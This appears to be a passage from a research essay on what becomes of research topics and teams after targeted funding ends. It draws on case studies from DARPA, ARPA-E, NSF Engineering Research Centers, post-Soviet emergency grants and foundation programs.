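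Babina and colleagues think private money explains much of this pattern. Total funding fell by only 14%, half as much as federal funding, because some researchers found money elsewhere. In fields where companies already paid for research, private funding rose by about 29%, although this estimate is imprecise. Companies usually want rights to the results, whereas federal grants generally leave researchers free to publish them or start their own companies. Most of the extra patents were rarely cited, and they were more likely to belong to a private firm.

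But the private share of researchers' funding rose by only 3 percentage points on average, from about 13%. This shift could still explain the patents if a few researchers switched almost entirely to company sponsors. Others may have chosen more practical projects because they hoped to attract a sponsor, even if they never found one.

A count of the people or papers on a topic could miss an important change in the research. A researcher who loses a federal grant to study how a protein works might continue with company money to test drugs that block it. She would still be working on the topic, but she may publish less about the protein itself, and the company may own what she finds. Researchers whose topics are unlikely to lead to a product don't have this option.

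Cuts that last for decades also seem to push people out of university research. *Retreating from Science*, a National Bureau of Economic Research paper, examines the US Department of Defense's withdrawal from university research after 1970. The department's funding for this research fell by nearly two thirds by the mid-1970s and never fully recovered. Early-career scientists with military funding in 1970 were more likely than their peers to leave universities, and many went to industry. Some became more likely to patent, but fewer people earned PhDs and universities produced less research. The fall in PhDs also meant fewer people who might have taken up the topic later.

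### Emergency grants after the Soviet collapse

Soviet scientists lost nearly all their funding at once when the country broke up in 1991. Many leading researchers emigrated and thousands of others left science (Dezhina and Graham, 2002). The financier George Soros responded with emergency grants of $500, about a year's salary for a scientist at the time. Ganguli (2017) estimated the effects of these grants in *Saving Soviet Science*.

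The money had to arrive quickly, so the rules were simple. According to Ganguli's 2011 draft of *Saving Soviet Science*, applicants needed at least three papers in approved journals since 1988, a 1992 income of no more than $1,000, and a promise to spend most of 1993 on research. Those who met the rules received the money automatically. The payments came only four months after the announcement, so scientists had little chance to publish an extra paper to qualify.

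Ganguli compared scientists who just reached the cutoff of three papers with those who just missed it. If the two groups were otherwise alike, the grant should explain any later difference between them. She found that the grant more than doubled publications for scientists near the cutoff and made them more likely to remain in science, and that these effects were long-lasting. More than 28,000 scientists received $500 each, so the grants cost only about $14 million in total.

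The comparison is less exact than it sounds, because a scientist with three papers has published 50% more than one with two. Ganguli partly addressed this by also using difference-in-differences. She tracked the scientists through a publication database, which may make it hard to distinguish those who left science from those who kept a research job but stopped publishing.

The results also apply only to scientists near the cutoff, not to top scientists, who might have found work abroad. In the draft, the grants reduced emigration only in Moscow. They kept people in science mainly outside Moscow, where there were fewer other jobs and sources of money. This retention pattern is consistent with the R01 laboratories, where late funding affected only people without another grant.

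The grants did not require anyone to take up a new topic. A scientist who got through the worst year could continue her old work or move to any topic a Western collaborator would fund. The grants therefore show that a small sum can keep people in research, but not that it would keep them on a subject chosen by a funder.

### The terminations of 2025

In 2025 NIH and NSF each terminated more than a thousand grants before their end dates. Many covered subjects that the Trump administration opposed, such as diversity and gender, and others belonged to universities it was in dispute with. In June a federal judge ruled that hundreds of the NIH terminations were illegal, and NIH restored many of the grants. The Supreme Court partly suspended that ruling in August, on the grounds that claims over terminated grants probably belonged in a different court. Some universities, including Columbia, recovered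 grants through settlements with the government. Termination counts therefore depend on when they were made and whether they include frozen payments and grants that the agencies later restored.

A laboratory whose grant was restored after three months had still been through something like an R01 gap, but with less warning and less reason to expect a renewal. Tham and colleagues' results suggest that some junior staff would have left by then and would not have come back. Those results come from an earlier period, so this is only a prediction about 2025.

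*Existential dread* (Sundstrom, Olivant and Brewe, 2026) surveyed three groups of American physicists about how the changes in federal funding had affected their research. Between July 2025 and January 2026, it received usable answers from 54 associate professors, 96 graduate students and postdocs, and 104 undergraduates. More than half of each group called the effect negative or very negative, and the professors were the most negative. Common complaints included lost grants, insecure jobs and worries about future funding. One professor had two awards suspended in March 2025 and expected to lose up to 18 months of funding on each.

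These answers mix things that had happened, such as suspended awards, with things that people feared, such as not finding a job. The survey relied on professors to report the suspensions, and worry about finding a job doesn't show that someone has left physics. In an American Institute of Physics survey that Sundstrom and colleagues cite, about a third of 115 department heads expected to admit fewer PhD students, which likewise doesn't show that admissions fell.

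The sample is also unusual. All the professors held grants of up to $1.3 million from the Gordon and Betty Moore Foundation, a private funder, so they had a buffer that many of their colleagues lacked. Most still reported harm, which suggests that private money can keep a laboratory open without making up for everything it loses. The students and postdocs had registered for conferences for women and gender minorities in physics, so the survey would have missed people who had already given up on the field. It also had no question about whether anyone had changed topic.

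Physics was less exposed than some other fields because quantum computing and artificial intelligence remained government priorities. Congress also passed budgets in early 2026 that largely restored funding, although the agencies were slow to pay it out. The restored total would not help researchers much if their subjects had fallen out of favor and the new grants went to other subjects.

The court case could eventually allow a better test, because the June ruling covered only grants connected to the states and organizations that had sued. An analyst could compare researchers who had similar grants terminated at public universities in states that sued and states that did not. Payroll and tax records would show who changed jobs, and grant records would show who found another funder. Changes of topic would take longer to measure because papers appear some time after the research.

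### What carries over to a planned expiry

The R01 results arose even though everyone knew when the grants would expire. Laboratory heads usually applied for renewal about a year ahead, but they didn't know whether or when new money would come. A team hoping for a follow-on grant faces the same uncertainty when a targeted grant ends, so some junior staff will probably leave early in that case too.

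If a funder says from the start that it will not renew a grant, a laboratory head can hire people on contracts that end when the grant does. One laboratory head told Tham and colleagues that they timed hires this way. The people hired then have time to find good jobs, which should reduce the harm to their careers. Advance notice helps the topic less, because they still leave and the laboratory has no money to replace them.

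Babina and colleagues' results apply to the end of a targeted program when that program was the main source of money for its topic. A planned end date gives researchers time to look for other funders, but it does not make more funding available. If companies are interested, the work may continue in a more applied and less open form. If other public funders support the topic, much of the effect should disappear.

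Effects as large as those Ganguli found depend on a much more general collapse than the end of a targeted grant. A scientist in a wealthy country whose targeted grant expires still has a salary or can find another job, so a small payment would probably change less. A postdoc in a laboratory with no other grant may be an exception, because a few months of pay could determine whether she is still there when the next grant arrives.

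Terminations also interrupt work, which a planned expiry mostly avoids, so evidence from 2025 would exaggerate the effects when a funder honors its grants and then stops. But studies that follow only grant holders will underestimate the losses from a planned expiry. The R01 gaps had almost no effect on faculty, so a retention rate that counts only faculty could be 100% even if every postdoc who knew the new methods had left.

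## What became of DARPA and ARPA-E topics when the programs closed

When a targeted program expires, the funder can try to find someone else to fund the topic. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds high-risk research for the US military, designs its programs to support a topic for a few years and then close. It expects the armed forces, companies or another agency to continue whatever worked. ARPA-E applies the same model to energy. Popp and colleagues found that ARPA-E grants moved scientists towards clean energy, but they did not identify who took over a topic after its program closed. Evidence on who takes over comes mostly from histories of individual programs.

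### How a program begins and ends

A program manager proposes the topic, chooses the teams and runs the program. Most managers come from a university, a company or the military and stay for three to five years, about as long as a program lasts. They set milestones and can drop a team that misses them. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (Gunning, 2016), a briefing for possible applicants, covered the program's milestones, evaluation and final deliverables before DARPA had funded anyone.

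This emphasis on milestones owes a lot to George Heilmeier, who became DARPA's director in 1975. He asked the same questions about every proposal, including what was new about the idea, how to measure success and what the "mid-term exams" would be. Roland and Shiman (2002) report in *Strategic Computing* that DARPA's computing office spent about 60% of its money on basic research in the early 1970s, but about 60% on applied work under Heilmeier.

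DARPA calls the handover at the end of a program "transition". Under Tony Tether, its director from 2001 to 2009, DARPA often funded a project only if a military service had budgeted money to continue it, according to the Good Science Project's *The Autonomous Land Vehicle, Pilot's Associate, and Battle Management*. ARPA-E has no customer in its own department to take over projects in this way. It assigns each program an adviser who helps the teams find investors and work out what their technology would have to cost.

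Because program managers serve fixed terms, the person at the agency who knows a topic best often leaves at about the time its funding ends, and the next manager usually wants to start something new.

### Which programs people write about

Roland and Shiman report some estimates that as many as 85% of DARPA projects fail. The programs with published histories are mostly famous ones, so they probably give too favorable a picture. Suppose DARPA closes 100 programs and the topic survives in 20 cases. If historians write about ten of those 20 and only four of the other 80, the topic survives in 71% of the programs they cover, compared with 20% of all the programs.

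Nobody has compared these programs with matched controls, such as similar topics that DARPA considered but did not fund. Staff also wrote some of the accounts. Roland and Shiman were more independent, although DARPA commissioned their book. The agency later withdrew its support, and the historians never got full access to its records. They found more and better documents in the garages, attics and basements of former employees.

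The best-documented programs ended in different ways:

| Program | Years | How the funding ended | Who paid for the topic next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speech Understanding Research | 1971–1976 | DARPA did not fund a successor | IBM and other companies, then DARPA again |
| Strategic Computing | 1983–1993 | DARPA moved part of it into a new program and dropped much of the rest | Several federal agencies, mainly for fast computers |
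| Explainable AI | 2017–2021 | Planned expiry | Companies and general research funders |
| ARPA-E fusion | Projects started 2018–2022 | Each project had its own end date | Private investors and the Department of Energy |

### Speech recognition after 1976

In 1971 DARPA began a five-year program called Speech Understanding Research, which cost about $3 million a year. It aimed to build a computer that could understand connected speech from many people, using a 1,000-word vocabulary and misunderstanding fewer than 10% of sentences. Carnegie Mellon University and two companies, BBN and System Development Corporation, built the main systems. By the end, Carnegie Mellon's Harpy had met the targets, although only for a restricted set of sentences. BBN's system understood about half of its test sentences.

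DARPA then stopped funding speech research altogether. Roland and Shiman write that the field did not seem to be making adequate progress and that Heilmeier cut its funding when it missed its benchmarks. This is hard to reconcile with Harpy's result, unless DARPA doubted that a system limited to such simple sentences would ever be useful. The program had reached its planned end, so the researchers lost a follow-on program rather than existing grants.

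Speech research continued at IBM, where Frederick Jelinek had led a group since 1972. The group treated recognition as a statistical problem, in which the computer looks for the words most likely to have produced a given sound. One of its members, James Baker, had built a similar system as a student at Carnegie Mellon during the DARPA program. In 1982 he and his wife Janet founded Dragon Systems, which later sold dictation software.

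DARPA resumed funding speech and language research in the mid-1980s. Church (2017), in *Emerging trends*, credits this to Charles Wayne, a program manager who made evaluation central, and argues that no other kind of program could have won funding in America at the time. Wayne's *A Snapshot of Two DARPA Speech and Natural Language Programs* describes an emphasis on objective performance tests. These tests let a funder check each year whether the systems were improving, without relying on researchers' promises.

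Some of the earlier grant holders returned when funding resumed. Strategic Computing, DARPA's large computing program of the 1980s, paid eight contractors for research on continuous speech and made Carnegie Mellon responsible for combining their results. The new systems used statistical methods like IBM's. By the end of the program, they met the original goal of recognizing 10,000 words from any speaker against moderate background noise.

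In 1980, four years after its first speech program ended, DARPA was not funding speech research, and the topic might have seemed to have failed. By 1990, the field was thriving, with Carnegie Mellon near its center. The National Academies' *Funding a Revolution* (1999) includes speech recognition among the successes of government research. But the 1971 grants deserve only part of the credit, because companies kept the topic going for almost a decade and supplied some of the methods.

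Government funding for speech and language then continued almost without a break for three decades, which is unusual for DARPA topics. Church attributes much of this to Wayne. Another manager might have succeeded too, since computers were getting faster and companies were becoming interested. Still, the contrast with 1976 suggests that a topic is more likely to stay funded when someone at the funder keeps arguing for it.

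### Machine translation after an official verdict

In 1964 the US government set up a committee, chaired by John Pierce of Bell Labs, to judge progress in machine translation. Its 1966 report, known as the ALPAC report, found that machine translation was slower, less accurate and more expensive than human translation. Government agencies then cut their spending on it sharply.

The ALPAC report gave other funders a reason to think badly of the topic, which a program's expiry alone does not do. It also gave researchers and students a reason to choose other topics, even if they could have found money. We therefore can't tell how much of the decline came from the cuts and how much from the report's criticism, and the case probably overstates what happens to a topic after an ordinary program ends.

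Even so, work on machine translation continued. Peter Toma, who had worked on it at Georgetown University, founded the company Systran in 1968. The US Air Force soon used its software to translate Russian technical documents, and the European Commission bought a version in the 1970s. These customers needed to read or produce more text than human translators could handle, so even rough translations were useful to them.

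Church also blames Pierce for the funding winter in speech, because Pierce criticized speech recognition in the 1969 letter "Whither Speech Recognition". But DARPA started Speech Understanding Research two years after that letter, so Pierce's opinion wasn't enough to stop it. Heilmeier's decision is a more direct cause of the gap after 1976, although Pierce's criticism may have made that decision easier to defend.

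### Strategic Computing

DARPA began the largest of these programs in 1983 to create a new generation of "machine intelligence technology" (*Strategic Computing*, 1983). The agency wanted faster chips to lead to faster computers, which would run better AI software and eventually military applications. Over ten years it paid just over $1 billion to universities, large defense companies and start-ups.

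DARPA's Strategic Computing program didn't achieve machine intelligence, and it never had a clear end. DARPA stopped publishing annual reports on it after 1988 and gradually stopped mentioning it to Congress. The work on fast computers moved into a new federal program called high performance computing, but much of the AI work did not. According to Roland and Shiman, only the accountants noticed when Strategic Computing formally ended on June 30, 1993.

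The ending was quiet partly because DARPA's goals had changed. Stephen Squires, who ran the computer design work, had backed machines that split a problem among many processors. These machines turned out to be good at scientific calculations but hard to program for AI. DARPA and other agencies then chose scientific problems that suited the machines. In its 1992 budget, the White House requested $638 million for high performance computing across the government, $149 million more than the year before.

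Whether the topic survived depends on how one defines it. Research on parallel computers grew after the handover, although Thinking Machines, a start-up that DARPA had supported heavily, filed for bankruptcy in 1994. Research on expert systems, programs that apply rules collected from human specialists, did much worse. DARPA paid two start-ups, Teknowledge and IntelliCorp, to build a general tool that it hoped would work in any field, but neither succeeded. When Teknowledge's contract ran out, the company closed its research division and went back to consulting and writing custom software.

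Individual researchers did not always share their company's fate. Richard Fikes, who had led the work at IntelliCorp, left in 1987 for Stanford University, where he hoped for more stable funding. He continued to study how computers can represent knowledge. His colleague Conrad Bock stayed at IntelliCorp and used what he had learned in his later work there.

The driverless vehicle project had a better outcome than its official history suggests. DARPA gave the defense company Martin Marietta a $10.6 million contract to build a vehicle that could drive itself along a road and across country. Ronald Ohlander, the program manager for AI, worried that the company would be too busy preparing demonstrations to try new software, so he also paid Carnegie Mellon to develop a smaller test vehicle.

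DARPA cancelled Martin Marietta's vehicle, but Carnegie Mellon continued to build new versions of its own vehicle, NavLab, with help from other federal programs. Carnegie Mellon won the last of the races for driverless vehicles that DARPA held between 2004 and 2007. Google hired people from that team and from Stanford's for its own driverless car project. Carnegie Mellon had kept working on the topic for about 20 years before there was much commercial demand, although it had public money throughout.

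A handover can also damage the research. Pilot's Associate was a project to build software that would advise fighter pilots during a mission. After Lockheed, one of two contractors, gave an impressive demonstration in 1988, DARPA told the Air Force to stop experimenting and deliver a product that could go into an existing aircraft. The engineers switched to safer, more conventional technology. The final 1992 version was officially a success, but Carl Lizza, an Air Force scientist on the project, considered it a failure. No such system was in operational use by the end of the decade.

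The Navy, in contrast, got two working systems for planning and analysis. Their developers had tested early versions at the Pacific Fleet's headquarters, using the same data the officers there received. This suggests that a handover goes better when the future user takes part early, but two projects are too few to be confident.

### Explainable AI

Most modern AI systems learn from examples, so even their developers often can't tell why a system gave a certain answer. DARPA's Explainable AI program aimed to make such systems easier for users to understand and trust. Gunning, Vorm and colleagues (2021) write in *DARPA's Explainable AI (XAI) program* that the agency formulated the program in 2015 and ran it from 2017 to 2021. Gunning and one of the three coauthors worked at DARPA.

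The program paid teams at universities and research companies. Some built systems that could explain their output, and another studied the psychology of explanation. One recipient, BBN, had also worked for DARPA on speech in 1971 and on language in the 1980s, so it had stayed with the agency for decades while its topics changed.

Before its explainable AI program began, DARPA asked for a final library of software that others could refine and use in defense or commercial products, according to the call quoted in *DARPA accepting proposals for explainable AI*. Such a library can help research on a topic continue after the grants end because newcomers don't have to rebuild the tools. But someone has to maintain it, and the people who wrote it may have no money to do so.

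The number of papers on explainable AI has grown enormously since 2017, including after DARPA's program ended. The program can't explain all of this growth. LIME, one of the most popular methods, appeared in 2016, before the program started. In 2018 the European Union's data protection law took effect, and many lawyers and researchers thought it gave people a right to an explanation of automated decisions. AI research as a whole was also expanding. If papers on explanation triple while all AI papers triple too, the topic's share of AI research stays the same.

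Relabelling also makes keyword searches unreliable. Researchers who had written about "interpretable" models could switch to "explainable AI", a term DARPA helped to make popular, and a search for it would count them as new to the topic. The search would also miss anyone who took the program's ideas into research that goes by another name. A better test would compare the later papers of funded teams with those of unsuccessful applicants, but no study seems to have done this.

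Even less is known about GARD, a DARPA program that began around 2020 to protect AI systems against inputs designed to deceive them. There seems to be no published account of what its grant holders did afterwards. The program also ended so recently that many of their later papers would still report work it funded.

### Fusion after ARPA-E

Fusion releases energy by joining light atoms, and most public money for it has gone to a few very large machines. The Department of Energy also supported smaller, possibly cheaper designs until around 2010, and ARPA-E resumed that support a few years later. Between 2018 and 2022, ARPA-E started 47 fusion projects with about $108 million of federal money, according to *Retrospective of the ARPA-E BETHE-GAMOW-Era Fusion Programs and Project Cohorts* (Hsu, Handley and colleagues, 2025). The largest group, BETHE, developed cheaper designs and components. Another,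 GAMOW, worked on materials and supporting technology.

In late 2024, nine of the 11 design and component projects in ARPA-E's BETHE program were still active. Most of the teams were incumbents, which may partly explain why retention looks so high. Hsu and colleagues don't separate projects that had used up their ARPA-E money from those that still had some. They also count whole projects, so a team could lose most of its junior staff and still count as active.

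More impressively, by May 2025 the projects and the companies that grew out of them had raised more than $500 million from investors since ARPA-E selected them. That figure excludes Commonwealth Fusion Systems, the best-funded company in the group. Zap Energy had raised more than $330 million since 2017, so it probably accounts for well over half of the total. ARPA-E had spent less than $15 million on Zap's design, including earlier university research and the teams that measured its results.

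ARPA-E may have helped Zap most by paying for two national laboratories to bring their own instruments to Zap's machine and measure its temperature and the particles it gave off. Investors could trust these results more than a company's own claims. Common tests in Wayne's speech research also made it easier for outsiders to see progress.

Investors might have paid for some of this work without ARPA-E. Commonwealth Fusion Systems announced a $115 million funding round in June 2019, five months before ARPA-E published the BETHE call. Five BETHE projects later led to awards from a larger Department of Energy program for private fusion companies, but three of the five companies existed before BETHE began. The other two, Realta Fusion and Thea Energy, grew out of BETHE projects, so they are better evidence of the program's effect.

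Thea's history also shows why a narrow definition of the topic can mislead. Its founders had a grant to use permanent magnets to build part of a stellarator, a twisted ring that holds hot fuel in a magnetic field. The price of neodymium, the metal they needed, then rose by more than 200%. They switched to a design with flat superconducting coils. They had left the topic of their grant but stayed in stellarator research, and in 2024 their company raised $20 million.

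Other projects stalled. The pandemic delayed construction of CTFusion's upgraded experiment, so it could run for only four to five months before the money ended. It is still unknown whether the design can work. PolyKrom Fusion, a spinoff of the University of Rochester's laser project, failed to raise money, partly because of a disagreement with the university.

Some GAMOW teams had no one to hand their work to. They had materials or components ready for testing in a fusion machine, but such tests had low priority at the public machines, and most private machines weren't powerful enough. A team could meet all its milestones and still have to stop. A longer grant would not have solved the problem unless the funder had also found or built a place to test.

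ARPA-E never entirely stopped funding fusion, so it is hard to judge how the topic would have done without the agency. When Hsu's term as program director ended in 2022, Ahmed Diallo took over most of the projects, and in 2024 he launched a new program on materials for the inner wall of a fusion machine. One national laboratory team from GAMOW received a further ARPA-E award for a design that came out of its first project. Hsu now works for Lowercarbon Capital, a venture firm that invests in fusion companies, so he has professional and financial reasons to see the programs as a success.

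### Industry demand and the original grant holders

A topic can outlive a program because companies want the results, or because the original grant holders find a way to continue. One can tell these apart by asking whether the topic would have survived if all the grant holders had quit when the money ended.

Without Carnegie Mellon, speech recognition would have survived, since IBM had its own group and its own reasons to continue. Progress would probably have been slower, though, because the field would have lacked the people Carnegie Mellon trained. Driverless vehicles would have lost more, because few other groups had comparable experience and no company was waiting to take over. Of these cases, Carnegie Mellon came closest to staying with a topic the way funders hope researchers will.

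Fusion needed both the grant holders and the investors. Without Zap's founders, its design might well have had no one to pursue it, but without investors the founders could not have built their machines. No fusion company sells electricity yet, so these investors are funding a future product. If they stop investing, the grant holders will again depend on public money, as they did before 2010.

Industry demand is therefore a good sign that a topic will survive, but a poor measure of a program's effect, because companies are most likely to take over topics they would have funded eventually. A funder that wants its money to make a difference may prefer topics that companies neglect, but it then has to find another public agency, a foundation or a patient university group to continue the work.

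Strong demand from companies can weaken the case for public funding. In 2017 the Jelinek workshop, an annual research workshop on speech and language, ran for the first time without government money, with companies paying for all of it. Public funders can then reasonably spend their money elsewhere, but research questions with no commercial use may lose their main source of support even while the field as a whole grows.

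## NSF centers and foundation programs with a planned end

NSF expects its Engineering Research Centers (ERCs) to find new money and continue on their own when NSF funding ends, whereas DARPA expects someone else to take over a topic when one of its programs closes. Each ERC brings together researchers from several university departments and works with companies that pay a membership fee. ERCs have studied computer-assisted surgery, earthquake damage and data storage, among other subjects.

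An ERC now receives funding for up to ten years, starting at $3.5 million in the first year and rising to at most $6 million a year, according to the ERC Association, a network of the centers. The earliest centers had 11 years. NSF reviews each center in its third and sixth years and can end its funding early. In the last two years of the term, NSF gradually reduces its payments. A center that completes the term "graduates" from the program and can win another ERC award only with a substantially different vision. The ERC Association's *Section 4.7*, part of a manual for the centers, advises them to start planning for graduation by year three and to have a business plan by year five.

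Few targeted programs end this gently, so if research teams can stay together after their main grant expires, ERCs should be among the most likely to do it.

### What shrank after graduation

Williams and Lewis (2010), in *Post-Graduation Status of National Science Foundation Engineering Research Centers*, surveyed the directors of all 33 centers that had graduated by January 2010. NSF commissioned the survey to follow up on studies by the research institute SRI International in 1997 and 2000. Twenty-seven of the centers (82%) were still operating, and 23 of those still combined research, teaching and collaboration with industry as NSF had intended.

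Most had become smaller, however. The table shows the share of centers that reported a decline after graduation:

| Decline in | All responding centers | Surviving centers only |
|---|---|---|
| Funding | More than 80% | More than 70% |
| Faculty | 62% | 47% |
| Graduate students | 57% | 40% |
| Undergraduates | 70% | 57% |

The median surviving center had a budget of about $2 million a year. The average was about $6 million, or roughly $4 million without one center at Mississippi State University that had almost $50 million. Centers still in the program averaged $7.6 million in 2009, of which NSF paid about 40%. The two groups are made up of different centers, but the gap suggests that many graduated centers lost more than NSF's contribution. Directors said that companies and state governments had joined partly because NSF's money added to theirs and partly because NSF's name reassured them.

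NSF had also paid for things that other funders avoided. According to the directors, companies valued long-term research but were generally unwilling to pay for it. After graduation, most centers took on more short-term, applied projects, much like the researchers in Babina and colleagues' study who lost federal money. Most also had fewer member companies than before, and 60% had abolished the post of education director. Only a few reported doing less interdisciplinary fundamental research, which is hard to reconcile with their other answers.

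SRI concluded in 2000 that strong industrial support could make it harder for a center to keep its original character. Williams and Lewis instead list such support among the factors associated with a successful transition. Both could be right, because companies can keep a center open while changing what it does.

### Surviving on a different topic

A center that stays open may no longer work on the topic NSF funded. In the 2010 survey, 72% of the surviving centers reported that their field or industry had changed since graduation. More than 80% had started new research programs, and about half had changed their main research areas.

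The University of Florida's center began in 1994 with industrial problems such as moving powders and removing particles from waste. In 2000, while it still had NSF money, it added work on nanotechnology and biology. Its researchers later won a state grant to develop sensors for health care and security. By 2010 the center had about a third of its former budget. Williams and Lewis say its changes of direction helped it survive.

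Mississippi State's center broadened its topic instead of replacing it. It started in 1990 with computer simulations for engineering design. After graduating from the NSF program in 2001, it became a group of five centers that used powerful computers for work ranging from vehicle design to satellite images of farmland. Its budget rose from $17 million to almost $50 million, and its number of staff and students rose from 245 to 486. Most of this growth was outside the original kind of simulation, so counting only that work would miss it, and using the total budget would exaggerate how much the original topic grew.

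Changing topic did not reliably save a center. Eight of the ten most successful graduated centers had planned to continue as an ERC, and these ten made few or no changes to their missions. Only three of the eight centers with the most trouble had the same plan, and this group reported large shifts in mission. These shifts may have been a response to trouble rather than its cause, since a center whose topic still attracts money has little reason to change it.

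### The centers missing from the count

Surviving centers are easier to find than closed ones, and their directors are probably more willing to answer a survey. This is less of a problem for the 82% figure than for the figures on staff and money. NSF knew which centers it had funded, and Williams and Lewis established what had happened to all 33, but only 26 centers responded, and the less successful ones gave less information.

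The 82% also leaves out centers that never graduated. According to the ERC Association's *Chapter 9*, part of a history of the program, eight of the 64 ERCs that operated between 1985 and 2014 failed a renewal review and lost their funding early. The association's more recent *Status of ERCs by Year* reports that about 77% of 57 graduated centers, or 44, were still self-sustaining in June 2025. Including the eight that failed review, and assuming none of them survived, lowers the rate to 44 out of 65, or 68%.

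Many of the graduates in the 2010 survey had also had little time to fail. Grouping them by the year in which NSF first funded them, using the list in Williams and Lewis, makes this clear:

| First funded | Graduated centers | Still operating in 2010 | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1985–1988 | 14 | 8 | 57% |
| 1990–1999 | 19 | 19 | 100% |

The older centers had been without ERC money for about ten years or more, and most of the newer ones for five years or less. Age may not explain the whole difference, because many early centers spent their last years applying for a second ERC award, which only three won, while later centers looked for other money sooner. The 2025 figure implies about 13 closures, so some centers open in 2010 have probably closed since. But the overall survival rate has fallen only slightly in 15 years, partly because newly graduated centers keep joining the count.

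The "closed" category also covers different outcomes. One of its six centers, a bioprocess engineering center at MIT, had merged into a new ERC at the same university. North Carolina State University's center for making silicon chips did close, after the semiconductor industry shifted its research money away from silicon and the researchers failed to get comparable funding for molecular devices. But its laboratories became shared facilities, the faculty positions it had led to still existed, and its researchers won individual grants from NSF and chip companies. Tracking the researchers would have given a more favorable picture than listing the centers still open.

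The University of Colorado's center on optical computing closed even though its inventions were making money. Under an agreement with NSF and the university, it kept the royalties, which were about $30,000 a year at first. When royalties passed $1 million in 2005, the dean of engineering cancelled the agreement and took the money for the college. The center never recovered, although 14 companies had used its technology. This is the center's own account, but it shows that a center can depend on its university's goodwill as much as on its science.

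### A cheaper kind of center

NSF also supports industry-university cooperative research centers, in which companies pay fees and help choose the projects. NSF pays much less for these, about $220,000 a year for an average center with several university sites. Gray, Tornatzky and colleagues (2012) report in *Research Center Sustainability and Survival* that roughly two thirds of the centers launched over thirty years were still operating. This is lower than the headline figure for ERCs but almost the same as the 68% found when ERCs cut off early are included. If some of the two thirds were still receiving NSF money, the survival rate after funding ended was lower.

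The cheaper centers did not do better, even though they had less NSF money to replace, possibly because a small center depends on fewer people. Gray and colleagues studied four that failed and found problems such as poor planning for a new director, loss of university support and the lack of a doctoral program. These problems often made each other worse.

The successful centers took different forms. A steel research center at the Colorado School of Mines kept NSF's original model while the steel industry shrank and became more international. Ohio State University's welding center left the university and became an independent nonprofit, the Edison Welding Institute, which grew into one of the largest manufacturing research institutes in the world.

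### The Human Brain Project

The European Union funded the Human Brain Project from 2013 to 2023, but the project dropped its most famous goal long before the funding ended. The neuroscientist Henry Markram had proposed the project as a way to simulate the entire human brain on a computer. In 2014, hundreds of neuroscientists signed an open letter criticizing its aims and management. The project then changed its leadership and concentrated on shared tools, including a detailed atlas of the brain and software for simulating parts of it.

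In 2019 the project set up a nonprofit, EBRAINS, to run these tools after the end date. The EU had provided about €400 million of the project's roughly €600 million. It then awarded €38 million to develop EBRAINS from 2024 to 2026, or about €13 million a year, compared with €40 million a year during the project.

The institution therefore survived on about a third of its former EU funding, a drop similar to the one at Florida's ERC. Unlike an ERC, it still relied on its original funder. Nobody seems to have tracked how many of the project's 500 or so scientists continued their project work. Many were incumbents, so even a high retention rate would be weak evidence of the project's effect.

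### Behavioral economics

Foundations can end a program when they think a field no longer needs them, and some plan to close altogether. Behavioral economics, which uses psychology to study how people make economic decisions, is probably the best-known field that grew out of such a program. Two American charities, the Alfred P. Sloan Foundation and the Russell Sage Foundation, supported it from 1984 to 1992.

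The program's funding was relatively modest. Heukelom (2012) argues in *A Sense of Mission* that the program mattered mainly because it gave a common purpose to the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, the economist Richard Thaler and their associates. An early grant let Thaler spend a year working with Kahneman in Vancouver. All three were already working in the field before the program began. Kahneman and Tversky had published their main theory of decisions under risk in 1979, and Thaler was already using their ideas.

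They needed allies because many economists were hostile. Eric Wanner, the program's director, recalled in a conversation published by the Russell Sage Foundation that finance economists had used a 1986 conference in Chicago to ridicule the new approach. Response-mode funding might have been hard to win while reviewers held such views. Heukelom writes that American foundations commonly choose a few scientists and support them until they succeed.

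Funding for the topic continued after the program ended in 1992. Wanner had started the work at Sloan and became president of Russell Sage in 1986, according to *About Eric Wanner*, a profile by the American Academy of Political and Social Science. He took the topic with him. Russell Sage went on to pay for research projects, small grants for doctoral students and a two-week summer institute, which first met in 1994. It later merged the program into a broader one on decision-making, according to its *Behavioral Science and Decision Making in Context*.

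The behavioral economics case suggests that a small amount of money can have a large effect if someone at the funder stays with the topic for decades, as Charles Wayne did for speech research at DARPA. It doesn't show whether researchers stay when targeted funding stops. The summer institute may have been especially useful because it reached students who had not yet settled on a topic and had little to give up. They then took jobs in ordinary economics departments and published in general economics journals, so the field never depended on a center of its own.

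At Sloan, Wanner also started a program in cognitive neuroscience, another field that has since become large. He may have been unusually good at building fields, or at spotting ones that were about to grow. These two explanations have very different implications for a funder that wants to copy him.

### Biomedical engineering

The Whitaker Foundation spent much more. It opened in 1976 with money from the estate of the engineer Uncas Whitaker and spent more than $710 million on biomedical engineering before closing in 2006. It gave grants to nearly 1,500 researchers at the start of their faculty careers and fellowships to over 400 graduate students. Bloom (2005) reports that the foundation planned from the start to close eventually.

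Much of the Whitaker Foundation's later money went into departments and buildings. Boston University received $14 million in 2001, added $18 million of its own, and used the money to help pay for a new building, laboratories, courses and 12 new faculty members, according to its *A Milestone for Biomedical Engineering*. Whitaker's awards helped 38 universities establish biomedical engineering departments, according to Purdue University's *Purdue BME Receives Special $5M Award from Whitaker Foundation* (2003), although the Washington Examiner's *Scientists lose funding opportunities with closing of Whitaker Foundation* gives the number as 30. In the foundation's last ten years, the number of biomedical engineering departments in the country almost tripled to about 75.

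A department is harder to close than a research center because it teaches undergraduates, who bring in tuition, and its professors have permanent jobs in the subject. Directors of graduated ERCs complained that they constantly had to justify their centers to their universities, whereas a department with several hundred students rarely has to justify itself. When a grant expires, a researcher with a permanent post teaching biomedical engineering can change projects but would find it hard to return to, say, mechanical engineering.

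The field still lost a funder when the Whitaker Foundation closed. The Scientist's *Weaned, via Whitaker* reports that 31 researchers received the foundation's grants in 2005, some of nearly $100,000, knowing that it would soon be gone. *Engineering a Foundation's Demise*, in The Chronicle of Philanthropy, reports that some observers feared the closure would slow innovation by young bioengineers. The foundation's leaders replied that they had done all they could to get other organizations to take over.

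By then the field had a much larger public funder, the NIH institute for biomedical imaging and bioengineering, which Congress had created in 2000. Its 2006 budget was about $300 million, more than ten times what Whitaker had spent on the field in an average year. Some of that money came from grants that other NIH institutes already had, so it wasn't all new. Graduate enrollment in biomedical engineering also grew very rapidly over the decade to 2010, according to NSF statistics. That period includes the first years after the foundation closed.

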